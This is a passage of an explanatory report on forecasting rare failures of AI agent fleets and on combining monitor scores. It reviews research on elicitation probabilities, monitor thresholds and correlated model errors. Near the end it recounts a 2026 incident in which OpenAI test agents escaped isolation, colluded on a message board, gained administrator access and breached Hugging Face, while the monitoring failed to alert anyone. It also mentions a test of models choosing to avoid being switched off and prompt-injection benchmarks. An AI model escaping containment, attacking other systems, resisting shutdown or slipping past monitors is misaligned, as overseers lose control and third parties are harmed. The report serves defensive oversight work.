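These four tails look much more alike near the threshold. Between 25% and 50% of the losses above $1,000 are also above $2,000, depending on the shape, so an analyst who has seen only ordinary bad days could easily choose the wrong row.

"One in a million" is also only an average. If actions are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one action in any million exceeds the level, and a 26% chance that two or more do.

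Belzile and Davison quote a large-sample result that puts the standard error of the estimated shape at about (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of excesses. If the fleet takes a million actions a day, one day supplies about 100 losses above $1,000. With a true shape of 0.5, the standard error is then 0.15, so an estimate anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 would be unsurprising. If the scale is held fixed, an estimate of 0.2 puts the loss that one action in 100 million exceeds at $28,000, while an estimate of 0.8 puts it at $2 million. After 100 days the range narrows to between about $160,000 and $250,000, but by then the fleet has taken 100 million actions, so the forecast no longer extends beyond the data.

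The analyst also has to choose the threshold. A very high one leaves too few excesses, while a low one lets ordinary losses influence the tail estimate. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing it. They suggest keeping at least about 20 excesses, and advise against always keeping the same fraction of the data, because a larger sample lets the analyst look further into the tail. If the formula holds above one threshold, it holds with the same shape above any higher one, so the analyst can check the fit by raising the threshold several times and refitting. If the estimated shape keeps drifting, the extrapolation is unsafe.

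Extreme scores also tend to come in clusters. An agent that has misunderstood its task may take ten harmful actions in a row, which provide much less evidence than ten separate mistakes. The traditional solution is to keep only the highest score in each cluster.

Scores are harder to extrapolate than losses. The steps between ordinal scores have no fixed size, so there is no regular spacing to extend. Probabilities are evenly spaced but cannot exceed 1, so a straight extrapolation may produce impossible values.

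### A forecast from the ten riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate probabilities, intended to help developers who test a model on perhaps 1,000 prompts and then release it to users who send billions. If all 1,000 answers are harmless, counting failures gives the developer little information, but some prompts may have come much closer to causing a failure than others.

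Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Their forecast has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). Probabilities between 0 and 1 become scores that can take any value, so the forecast can never exceed 100%.
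3. Take the ten highest scores and assign each a rarity from its rank. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score represents about 1 prompt in 1,000 and the tenth-highest about 1 in 100.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the rarity on the other.
5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release, such as 90,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

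In extreme value theory, a straight line means that the converted scores have a shape parameter of zero. Jones and colleagues justify this assumption partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve as developers train them for longer, so it needs testing.

The line implies that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, so we divide by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase. For one prompt in 10,000, the exponent is 2.67 and the probability is about 1 in 460. For one in 100,000, the exponent is 1.78 and the probability is about 1 in 60. A developer who saw no failures in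 1,000 prompts would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to cause a failure in about 1 of every 60 attempts.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For speed, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer.

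The line was compared with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the converted scores and so depends mostly on the many ordinary prompts. The average log error in the table is how many powers of ten a forecast missed by, on average.

| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, average log error | 1.7 (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (about 250) |
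| Highest elicitation probability, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of prompts above a set probability, average log error | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 5,000) |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer to all the prompts, average log error | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 300) |

The line was better in every row, and fewer of its forecasts were too low, which is the error that gives false reassurance. It came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. But if that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so such a miss might mean forecasting 1 in a trillion when the truth was 1 in 300 million. A developer could ignore that difference for one prompt, but it may matter across billions of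 them.

The line's advantage over the log-normal fit also depended on the size of the test. In forecasts for 10,000 prompts, the line did no better when the test had 100 prompts, with an error of 2.15 against 2.10 for the log-normal fit. With 1,000 test prompts, the line's error fell to 1.29, while the log-normal fit's error barely changed. The ten highest of 100 scores are the top 10%, which may not be far enough into the tail for a straight line to describe it.

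In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average log error for the highest probability was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. In the main experiments, the chance of at least one harmful answer could be high even when no single prompt was very likely to produce one. Day B has the same pattern, since no single action is dangerous but about two incidents are expected.

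### Failures that take thousands of attempts to find

All of this requires measuring very small probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a single attempt can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the safety training. They took the answer each model produces when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers to every request. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

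| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe on one attempt, and Phi-4 looks about as safe. After 10,000 attempts, Llama had given a harmful answer to almost three times as many requests as Phi-4 had.

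With so many samples, the judge's mistakes could produce some of this increase. If the judge wrongly labelled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, and its mistakes were spread evenly, 63% of requests would have at least one answer labelled harmful by mistake. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, since an error rate of about one in 50,000 would be enough by itself to produce Olmo's 17.9%. Most of Llama's increase is therefore probably real, unless the judge makes more mistakes on Llama's answers.

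Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means generating more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduced this number with importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. The weighted results matched those from direct sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it's mainly useful to developers and organisations that run open-weight models.

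These estimates also depend heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without changing its meaning or trying to trick the model being tested. Some rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request, Phi-4's probability was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewrite. A forecast based on one wording per task could therefore be far too low, because people will phrase the same task in many ways.

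Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the worst case among new requests. If a share F of tested requests have a harm probability at or below some limit, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds the limit is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one tested request in 1,000 exceeds the limit, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 5,000 new requests will. The forecasts matched the results closely, but this was an easy test. The researchers made the forecasts from a random 30% of 7,725 rewritten requests and checked them against the other 70%, so the new set was little more than twice as large and mostly contained other versions of the same requests.

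### Bent tails and missing kinds of input

Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and later prompts from the same source. In real use, the source can change. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) investigates how the straight-line forecast can go wrong even when the source stays the same.

Some error comes from chance, because the line depends on just ten scores. With so few scores, chance tends to make the forecast slightly too high, which fits the finding that only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. The converted scores may also stop following the line beyond the test data. If they rise faster than the line, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high.

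The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of input that the test happens to lack. On Day A, for example, a random sample of 1,000 of the million actions has a 99% chance of missing all ten dangerous ones. Every score in the sample would then be 0.0000001, and no method could extrapolate from those scores to 0.2. Schwarzer and Niekum make the same point about models in general. A better forecasting formula won't help if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

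One test of the line used 85,601 messages that real people had sent to a chatbot and that moderation software had marked as toxic. The risk score was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With only 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently more predictable. Among the Gemma 3 models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next size up and 246 for the largest.

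These factors somewhat exaggerate the problem for an organisation with more data, since Jones and colleagues used at least 100 prompts and forecast better with 1,000. An offensive first word is also much milder than serious harm. Still, a fleet's work is probably more like this collection of real messages than like prompts that one model generated from one set of instructions. A risk owner should therefore expect some forecasts to be much too low.

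Multiplying every forecast by a safety factor would not reliably correct the errors, because forecasts can also be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 test prompts to forecast the highest score among 50,000, and overestimated both the length of the longest answer and the highest score from a toxicity classifier. Those scores seem to flatten out near an upper limit, but the forecast line continues past it.

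### Changing the model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum addressed this by changing the model so that the straight line describes it better. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a larger set that stood in for deployment. They forecast the larger set's highest scores from the small set, measured the error, and adjusted the model to reduce it.

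A model can also become more predictable by failing more often. In a trial run without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the model's highest probability of leaking a secret rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore allows only adjustments intended to lower a risk score.

The main language-model experiment was a game in which a small model had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes a typical error almost eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

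In a simulated world where an agent moves across a grid and avoids traps, the new training method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training to perform the task better. The new method had an advantage only after the researchers also corrected both forecasts using past errors. It then reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

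The improvement was smaller on the toxic messages from real people. A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of messages. An earlier attempt apparently did much better, but it ruined the models. In the ones that Schwarzer and Niekum checked, most replies to ordinary prompts consisted of asterisks. A model that gives no useful replies is easy to forecast, so anyone who uses this method also has to check that the model still works.

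Most organisations rent their models and cannot retrain them like this, but they can choose better test cases. If a kind of task makes up one session in 10,000, a random sample needs about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of including it. Testing some tasks of every known kind takes far fewer sessions, but it leaves out kinds that nobody has thought of.

### From prompts to agents

The language-model results in all three papers concern answers to prompts, not the actions of agents in deployment. Angell and colleagues tested single question-and-answer exchanges with models that do not reason before answering. The agent on the grid did take actions, but it was a small network in a simulation where the researchers could calculate the risks exactly.

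Jones and colleagues did forecast "misaligned actions", such as a model avoiding being switched off, but only in multiple-choice questions where the model chose between two described actions. They varied the instructions that developers give a model before a conversation, and forecast the highest probability of the bad choice under any version. Their average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. In the cases that matter most, where no tested instructions had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were closer together, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. Jones and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently without a list of options.

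Measuring elicitation probabilities for real agents would require running each task many times in a copy of its environment, with the same files, tools and incoming messages. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 sessions, which is four days of work for a fleet that completes 25,000 a day. Even then, if a task had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, 100 runs would usually produce no failures. Importance sampling could help in principle, but its weights multiply at every step and can become very uneven over a long session.

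An organisation can test forecasts on the monitor's past scores without running any agents. For example, it can take a random 10,000 of yesterday's million actions, forecast the highest score among the million, and compare the forecast with the actual highest score. If the method often fails over this hundredfold range, the organisation has no reason to trust it over the next one, from one day to 100 days.

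A good result would not prove that the forecast is safe to use. A faulty top score can distort the line, and if the ten highest scores are all exactly 1, the conversion makes them infinite, so no line can be fitted. The forecast also relies on yesterday's actions, and the agents or their work may have changed since then. It still doesn't account for how severe a failure would be.

### What a count of zero supports

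Many fleets have too little data for any of these methods, but their operators can report a count of zero for the worst kind of failure, as OpenAI did for its internal coding agents. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking about such a zero how thoroughly anyone looked, how many cases they studied, and for how long.

Probability theory can turn the answers into an upper limit. If each session independently has a chance p of a severe failure, the chance of no failures in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* finds the 95% upper bound by setting this equal to 5%:

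(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This approximation is known as the rule of three. If the failure rate were higher than this, the probability of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If the monitor catches only a fraction s of them, the chance that a session contains a failure and the monitor catches it is p × s. The same reasoning then gives an upper bound of about 3/(ns). For ten million sessions without a recorded failure:

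| Share of severe failures that the monitor catches | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in another ten million sessions, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (s = 1) | 3 in 10 million | 3 |
| 10% (s = 0.1) | 3 in a million | 30 |

If a monitor catches 10% of severe failures, up to 30 may also have already occurred in the sessions where it found none. If there were 30, the chance that the monitor missed them all would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

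The actual rate could be far below the bound, or even zero. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. The bound is useful for showing what the record cannot rule out. If a severe failure would cost $50 million, ten million sessions without one, even with a perfect monitor, cannot rule out an expected loss of $150 million over the next ten million sessions.

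Few organisations know s, the share of failures that get recorded, well. They can estimate it with planted test cases, but a small number of cases leaves a wide range. If the monitor catches 2 of 20, the best estimate of s is 10%, but the 95% lower limit is only about 1.8%. Using 1.8% instead of 10% raises the bound from 30 failures in ten million sessions to about 170. If people review the monitor's alerts before anyone records a failure, s also has to include their mistakes. For example, if the monitor catches half of the failures and reviewers recognise 80% of those, s is 0.4.

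False alarms matter less than missed cases. Surveys for infectious diseases have to allow for both, and *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives a formula that does. But when the monitor has raised no alerts, ignoring false alarms can only make the upper bound too high, so 3/(ns) is conservative.

The bound is too low when sessions fail together. Suppose the ten million sessions form 100,000 groups of 100, and all the sessions in a group have the same instructions and the same outcome. The organisation then has only 100,000 independent observations. Even with a perfect monitor, the upper bound is 3 in 100,000, or 300 failed sessions in ten million.

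Changes to the agents have a similar effect. If the organisation replaced the underlying model last week and has run 200,000 sessions since, the old model's count of zero may not apply to the new one. With a perfect monitor, the bound from the new sessions alone is 3 in 200,000, which is 50 times the bound from the full ten million.

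## Should scores be combined by action, by session, by agent or across the fleet?

A false alarm rate can be measured per action, per session or per agent, and the same monitor can have a very different rate for each. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of harmless actions, each independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session of ten actions is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. The table applies the same monitor to a fleet of 1,000 agents on a day when every action is harmless. Each agent completes 25 sessions of 40 actions that day.

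| Unit | Number per day | Share with at least one false alarm | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 |
| Session | 25,000 | 87% | about 21,800 |
| Agent | 1,000 | practically 100% | 1,000 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise a 5% false alarm rate for this monitor, but a reviewer who opens whole sessions would find nearly all of them flagged.

False alarms in a session are rarely independent. If one harmless feature of a task, such as a folder with an alarming name, sets off the monitor at every step, the alarms all fall in the same few sessions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives p and n × p as the limits on the false alarm rate per session, where p is the rate per action and n is the number of actions. With a 5% rate per action and ten actions, the rate per session could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. An organisation therefore can't work out its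 rate per session from its rate per action alone. It has to count how many of a set of harmless sessions contain an alarm.

Longer sessions are also more likely to be flagged by mistake if one flagged action is enough to flag a session. To flag only 5% of harmless 40-action sessions, a monitor with independent errors can flag only about 0.13% of harmless actions. At that rate, it would flag 23% of harmless 200-action sessions, so agents on long jobs would look worse than agents on short ones.

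The monitor is also more likely to catch real harm when a session contains several harmful actions. If it flags 30% of harmful actions and a session contains five, it has an 83% chance of flagging at least one, again assuming independence.

### A monitor that ranked well and caught nothing

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, by Xueping Gao, tests what happens when researchers measure a monitor on one unit and use it on another. The monitors included activation probes, which read signals inside the model. In the main experiment, an agent built on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, worked on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents with prompt injection. Gao ran each case ten times and had the monitors predict whether the agent would carry out the malicious instruction.

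One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts, so it usually scored unsafe attempts above safe ones. Gao then set an alarm threshold intended to give false alarms in at most 5% of cases, counting a case as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts set off the probe. No attempt in the test scored above that threshold, so the probe raised no false alarms but also detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

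Other monitors in the experiment had the opposite problem. Thresholds intended to give false alarms in 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% for one monitor and 20.0% for two others. If the test cases had resembled the ones Gao used to set the thresholds, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%. The cases therefore probably differed in a way that affected the monitors' scores, although the agent and the monitors had not changed. In a fleet with 25,000 harmless sessions a day, a 20% rate would produce 5,000 false alarms instead of the expected 2,500.

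Gao also calculated the minimum number of harmless cases an organisation needs to set a threshold. The most cautious threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless cases. It is too low only if all m cases score below the level that 5% of harmless cases exceed, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. As with the rule of three, 95% confidence requires this probability to be at most 5%, so m must be at least 59.

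| Permitted false alarm rate | Independent harmless cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Ten attempts at one case count as one case here. In a second experiment, with agents that used customer-management software, Gao had many recorded actions but only 23 independent harmless task templates. The probe's AUROC was 0.874, but no threshold could meet either the 5% or the 10% limit with confidence, so the system raised no alarms, which a dashboard would have displayed as a false alarm rate of zero.

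Meeting the minimum doesn't ensure a useful monitor. Gao had 100 harmless cases for the AgentDojo thresholds, and they still failed.

The results also changed with the number of attempts per case. At the 5% setting, a monitor that read only the visible text caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt and 2 of 38 with ten. The mix of cases differed, but more attempts also give harmless cases more chances to produce a high score, which raises the threshold.

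An overall rate can also hide one badly affected team. At the 5% setting, the text monitor raised two false alarms among 75 harmless cases, a rate of 2.7%. Both were in the group of tasks that used the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14.3%.

The experiments covered only one small model, and the 38 unsafe cases were two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance, so the results can't show how often probes fail in general. In two larger tests on other tasks, monitors with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 caught 64% and 72% of positive cases at the 5% setting. This is much better than having no monitor, but well below what those AUROCs might suggest.

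### Maximum, sum or product

An organisation needs a rule for combining the scores of a session's actions into one session score. Three rules are common when the scores are probabilities. In the table, session X has one action that scores 30% and 39 that score almost zero, while session Y has 40 actions that each score 2%.

| Rule | Session X | Session Y | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
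| Maximum | 30% | 2% | Chance of at least one incident, if the smaller risks occur only when the largest does |
| Sum | 0.3 | 0.8 | Expected number of incidents |
| 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) | 30% | 55% | Chance of at least one incident, if the actions are independent |

Sorting by the maximum puts session X first, while the other two rules put session Y first. The sum of calibrated scores gives the expected number of incidents however the actions are related, but it isn't a probability and can exceed 1. It equals the chance of at least one incident only if a session can never have more than one.

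The product rule can count one danger several times. Suppose an agent prepares, checks and sends a payment, and the monitor scores each step at 30% because the account number looks wrong. There is only one possible mistake, with a 30% chance. The maximum gives that figure, but the product rule gives 66% and the sum gives 0.9.

An organisation can avoid this by having the monitor estimate, at each step, the chance that the action causes the first incident, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. The product rule then works even if the steps are not independent, because subtracting each estimate from 1 and multiplying the results gives the chance that the session finishes without an incident. Preparing and checking the payment would score close to zero, and sending it would score 30%.

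If a monitor never scores an action below 1%, the product rule overstates the risk of long sessions, as totals do. A harmless session of 40 actions, each scored at 1%, gets a 33% chance of an incident, and one of 200 actions gets 87%. The maximum stays at 1% for both. It is therefore safer for ordering a reviewer's queue when a monitor's low scores are poorly calibrated, although it will miss sessions like Y.

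### Security tools that add up weak signals

Computer security teams have combined scores in this way for years. A crashed document reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing data are each too common to investigate, but all three on one machine in one day may mean an intrusion. Risk-based alerting, which practitioners first proposed in 2018, gives each event a score, adds up the scores for each user or machine, and alerts a person only when the total is high enough. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes such composite scores as common in production. The scores often also include the importance of the machine and the user's level of access.

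Until recently, the evidence came mainly from security teams' own accounts. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) cites one team whose false positive rate fell from 78% to 48%, and others that report 80% or even 800 times fewer alerts. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because a system can easily produce far fewer alerts by missing attacks.

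Uetz and colleagues ran the first systematic test, on eight sets of alerts from one company network and four test environments. They scored each alert by its severity level and by four patterns around it:

- how many alerts the same machine or user had produced recently
- how many different kinds of alert these were
- how rare the kind of alert was
- how irregular its timing was

Sorting alerts by severity alone gave an average AUROC of 0.72. The best single measure reached 0.87, and a weighted combination of all five reached 0.92, with less variation between datasets.

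The variety of alerts matters because one repeated alert can inflate a plain total. A misconfigured program can set off the same rule thousands of times, whereas a multi-stage attack tends to set off several different rules. An agent that hits the same permission error 500 times will have a high total but is probably just stuck. An agent with one permission error, one unusual file access and one message to an unfamiliar address will have a much lower total but may deserve more attention.

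Uetz and colleagues used the combined evidence to rank individual alerts instead of scoring each machine. They argue that an analyst who sees a high score for a machine still has to go through the alerts behind it.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) scores users, machines and services with a version of the product rule. Each new signal with weight w raises the current risk r to 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Signals with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 take the risk from 0 to 0.3, then 0.58, then 0.79. The system alerts at 0.7 if at least two signals agree or one is strong. The risk halves every six hours if no new signals arrive.

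Common signals receive less weight. In the recommended version, a signal's weight w is its severity score divided by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times its rule fires per day. A signal with a severity of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times. Because these weights are not probabilities, the risk calculated from them is not a probability either.

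Canale tested the system in a simulated company with about 415,000 events a day, and measured the share of attacks it found while raising at most ten false alarms a day. The system beat hand-tuned rules by 11 to 19 percentage points. A further version passed 40% of each signal's weight to connected users, machines and services. With the same signals, this raised the share of attacks found across several systems from 62% to 81%. Simple rules that judged each event alone found 73% of all attacks, but raised 4,640 false alarms a day.

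The simulation made attacks easier to find, because every system kept logs and every event carried the identifiers needed to connect it to others. On real login records from a single source, the tested systems found attackers within the ten-alarm limit only once. When the simulated company grew tenfold and the alarm limit stayed the same, the share of attacks found halved. A growing fleet of agents would have the same problem, because harmless activity would grow with it and take up more of the same few alerts.

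### Harm that no single action shows

All of these rules start from the scores of individual events, so they fail when every score is correctly close to zero. Suppose a company limits each agent to payments of $100,000, and ten agents each send $99,000 to the same account in one afternoon. Each payment is permitted and resembles thousands of others, so the monitor scores each at 0.01%. The ten scores add up to 0.001, and the product rule gives a 0.1% chance of an incident. Neither result reflects that $990,000 has gone to one recipient.

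The software has to group the actions by recipient to find this. Other cases require grouping by credential, data source, shared tool or original instruction. An organisation can't monitor every possible grouping, but it can cover the ones that connect agents to large losses, starting with those involving money, customer data and administrator access.

A fleet score covers only an organisation's own agents, so it can miss a failure that involves someone else's. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that some failures arise from interactions between agents, and that an organisation's ability to control these failures depends on who governs the agents. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can see and stop the whole system. If several organisations share a platform, each controls only its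 own part. On the open internet, nobody has authority over all the agents involved.

### When ten risks have one cause

Many agents can also make the same mistake separately because they share a model, a prompt or a tool. Day A's ten dangerous actions each score 0.2. If they are independent, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If they all depend on the same backup, which may be faulty, the chance is 20%, but a faulty backup would cause all ten incidents.

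The table also includes a case in between, where a shared fault has a 10% chance of causing all ten incidents and each action separately has about an 11% chance of causing one. The expected number of incidents from the ten actions is two in every row.

| Cause of the risk | At least one incident | Five or more | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate causes | 89% | 3% | 1 in 10 million |
| Partly shared | 72% | 10% | 10% |
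| One shared cause | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An executive who sees only the chance of at least one incident would think the bottom row is the safest, even though it would be the most worrying row for someone who has to staff the response.

A record without incidents is also less reassuring when risks have a common cause. If ten daily risks of 20% share one cause, the chance of five days without an incident is 33%, compared with about 1 in 70,000 if their causes are separate. Five days without an incident are therefore good evidence against ten separate 20% risks but weak evidence against a shared one.

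Because the ten risks have a common cause, a risk owner can remove them all by checking one backup. Grouping expected incidents by shared model, prompt, tool and service would show where a single repair prevents the most harm. It would also show how many actions could fail together, which the organisation can't work out from the scores alone.

### Language models often share mistakes

Using several different models may not solve the problem, because their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong answers to four-option questions would produce 33% agreement. Pairs from the same company agreed on errors only about two percentage points more often, and more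 accurate models agreed more often than less accurate ones. Adding a second model from another company may therefore provide little protection, especially if both models are accurate.

The overlap in errors was larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was correct on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

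*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates two measures of how much two models' errors overlap. Joint failure is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. Error agreement is the chance that they give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. Monitors that return only "harmful" or "harmless" can be wrong about an action in only one way, so their error agreement is always 100% and joint failure is the figure to measure.

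Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, 4% of harmful actions get past both, and joint failure (of the actions that at least one monitor misses, the share that both miss) is 11%. If they miss the same actions, 20% get past both, joint failure is 100%, and the second monitor adds nothing. An organisation can estimate this overlap with planted test cases before it pays for a second monitor. These benchmark results come from questions with known answers, so monitors of real agents could overlap more or less.

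### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the test involved tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

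The 700 failures were not independent. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. Many also had a common cause for their behaviour, because the test had unintentionally given them tasks that were impossible to solve properly. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Multiplying the risk of one agent by the number of agents could have given a reasonable average and still have been useless for predicting an event of this size.

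Several warnings came before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in the same cybersecurity test communicating through a shared internal service. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, heavy activity by the agents took the service down. After finding that agents had gained administrator access, responders took the service offline and repaired it. The tests resumed on 7 July.

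OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. At the time of the outage, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or understand how much the communication mattered. Each event could be explained separately, as a misbehaving agent, a side effect of a security test or a broken service. Grouping the events by shared service would have shown them all in one place.

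A simple count might also have helped. Wijk and colleagues found that within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over 1,000 messages. If one agent in 10,000 normally uses a shared service in some unusual way, the organisation would expect about three among 30,000 agents, so 50 would stand out even if the monitor gave each of them a low score. This calculation is made in hindsight, and it works only if somebody is already counting that kind of use. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

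The attack on Hugging Face's systems ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company learned of the breach only about a week later. An alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that revealed the connection to the attack.

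Hugging Face had a similar problem with weak signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits detection of the intrusion to correlating signals that a language model had sorted. Its later timeline, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, says defenders had to connect "thousands of low-signal events across several systems", with the successful route hidden among thousands of failed attempts. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority as they should have. Together, these accounts suggest that combining the signals revealed the attack, but too late to prevent the break-in.

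Neither company could see the whole incident alone. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own incident response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same event.

OpenAI later examined a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. The total rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. A fleet-wide count of all unauthorised messages would have shown almost no change.

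OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has already studied that failure, so its judgement is weak evidence about how the monitoring would handle the next one. The company also now expects the teams it calls to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued even after responders had confirmed that the agents were communicating.

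## Can a language model write the summary?

An overseer cannot tell from risk scores and counts alone what the agents did. Day A's ten scores of 0.2 could come from ten deleted tables or ten payments to a stranger, and a risk owner would respond differently to each. Organisations therefore also use language models to read agents' logs and summarise what the agents did. These summaries are good at revealing common patterns, including some that no single score would show, but they can easily omit a case that occurs only once.

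### Grouping similar records

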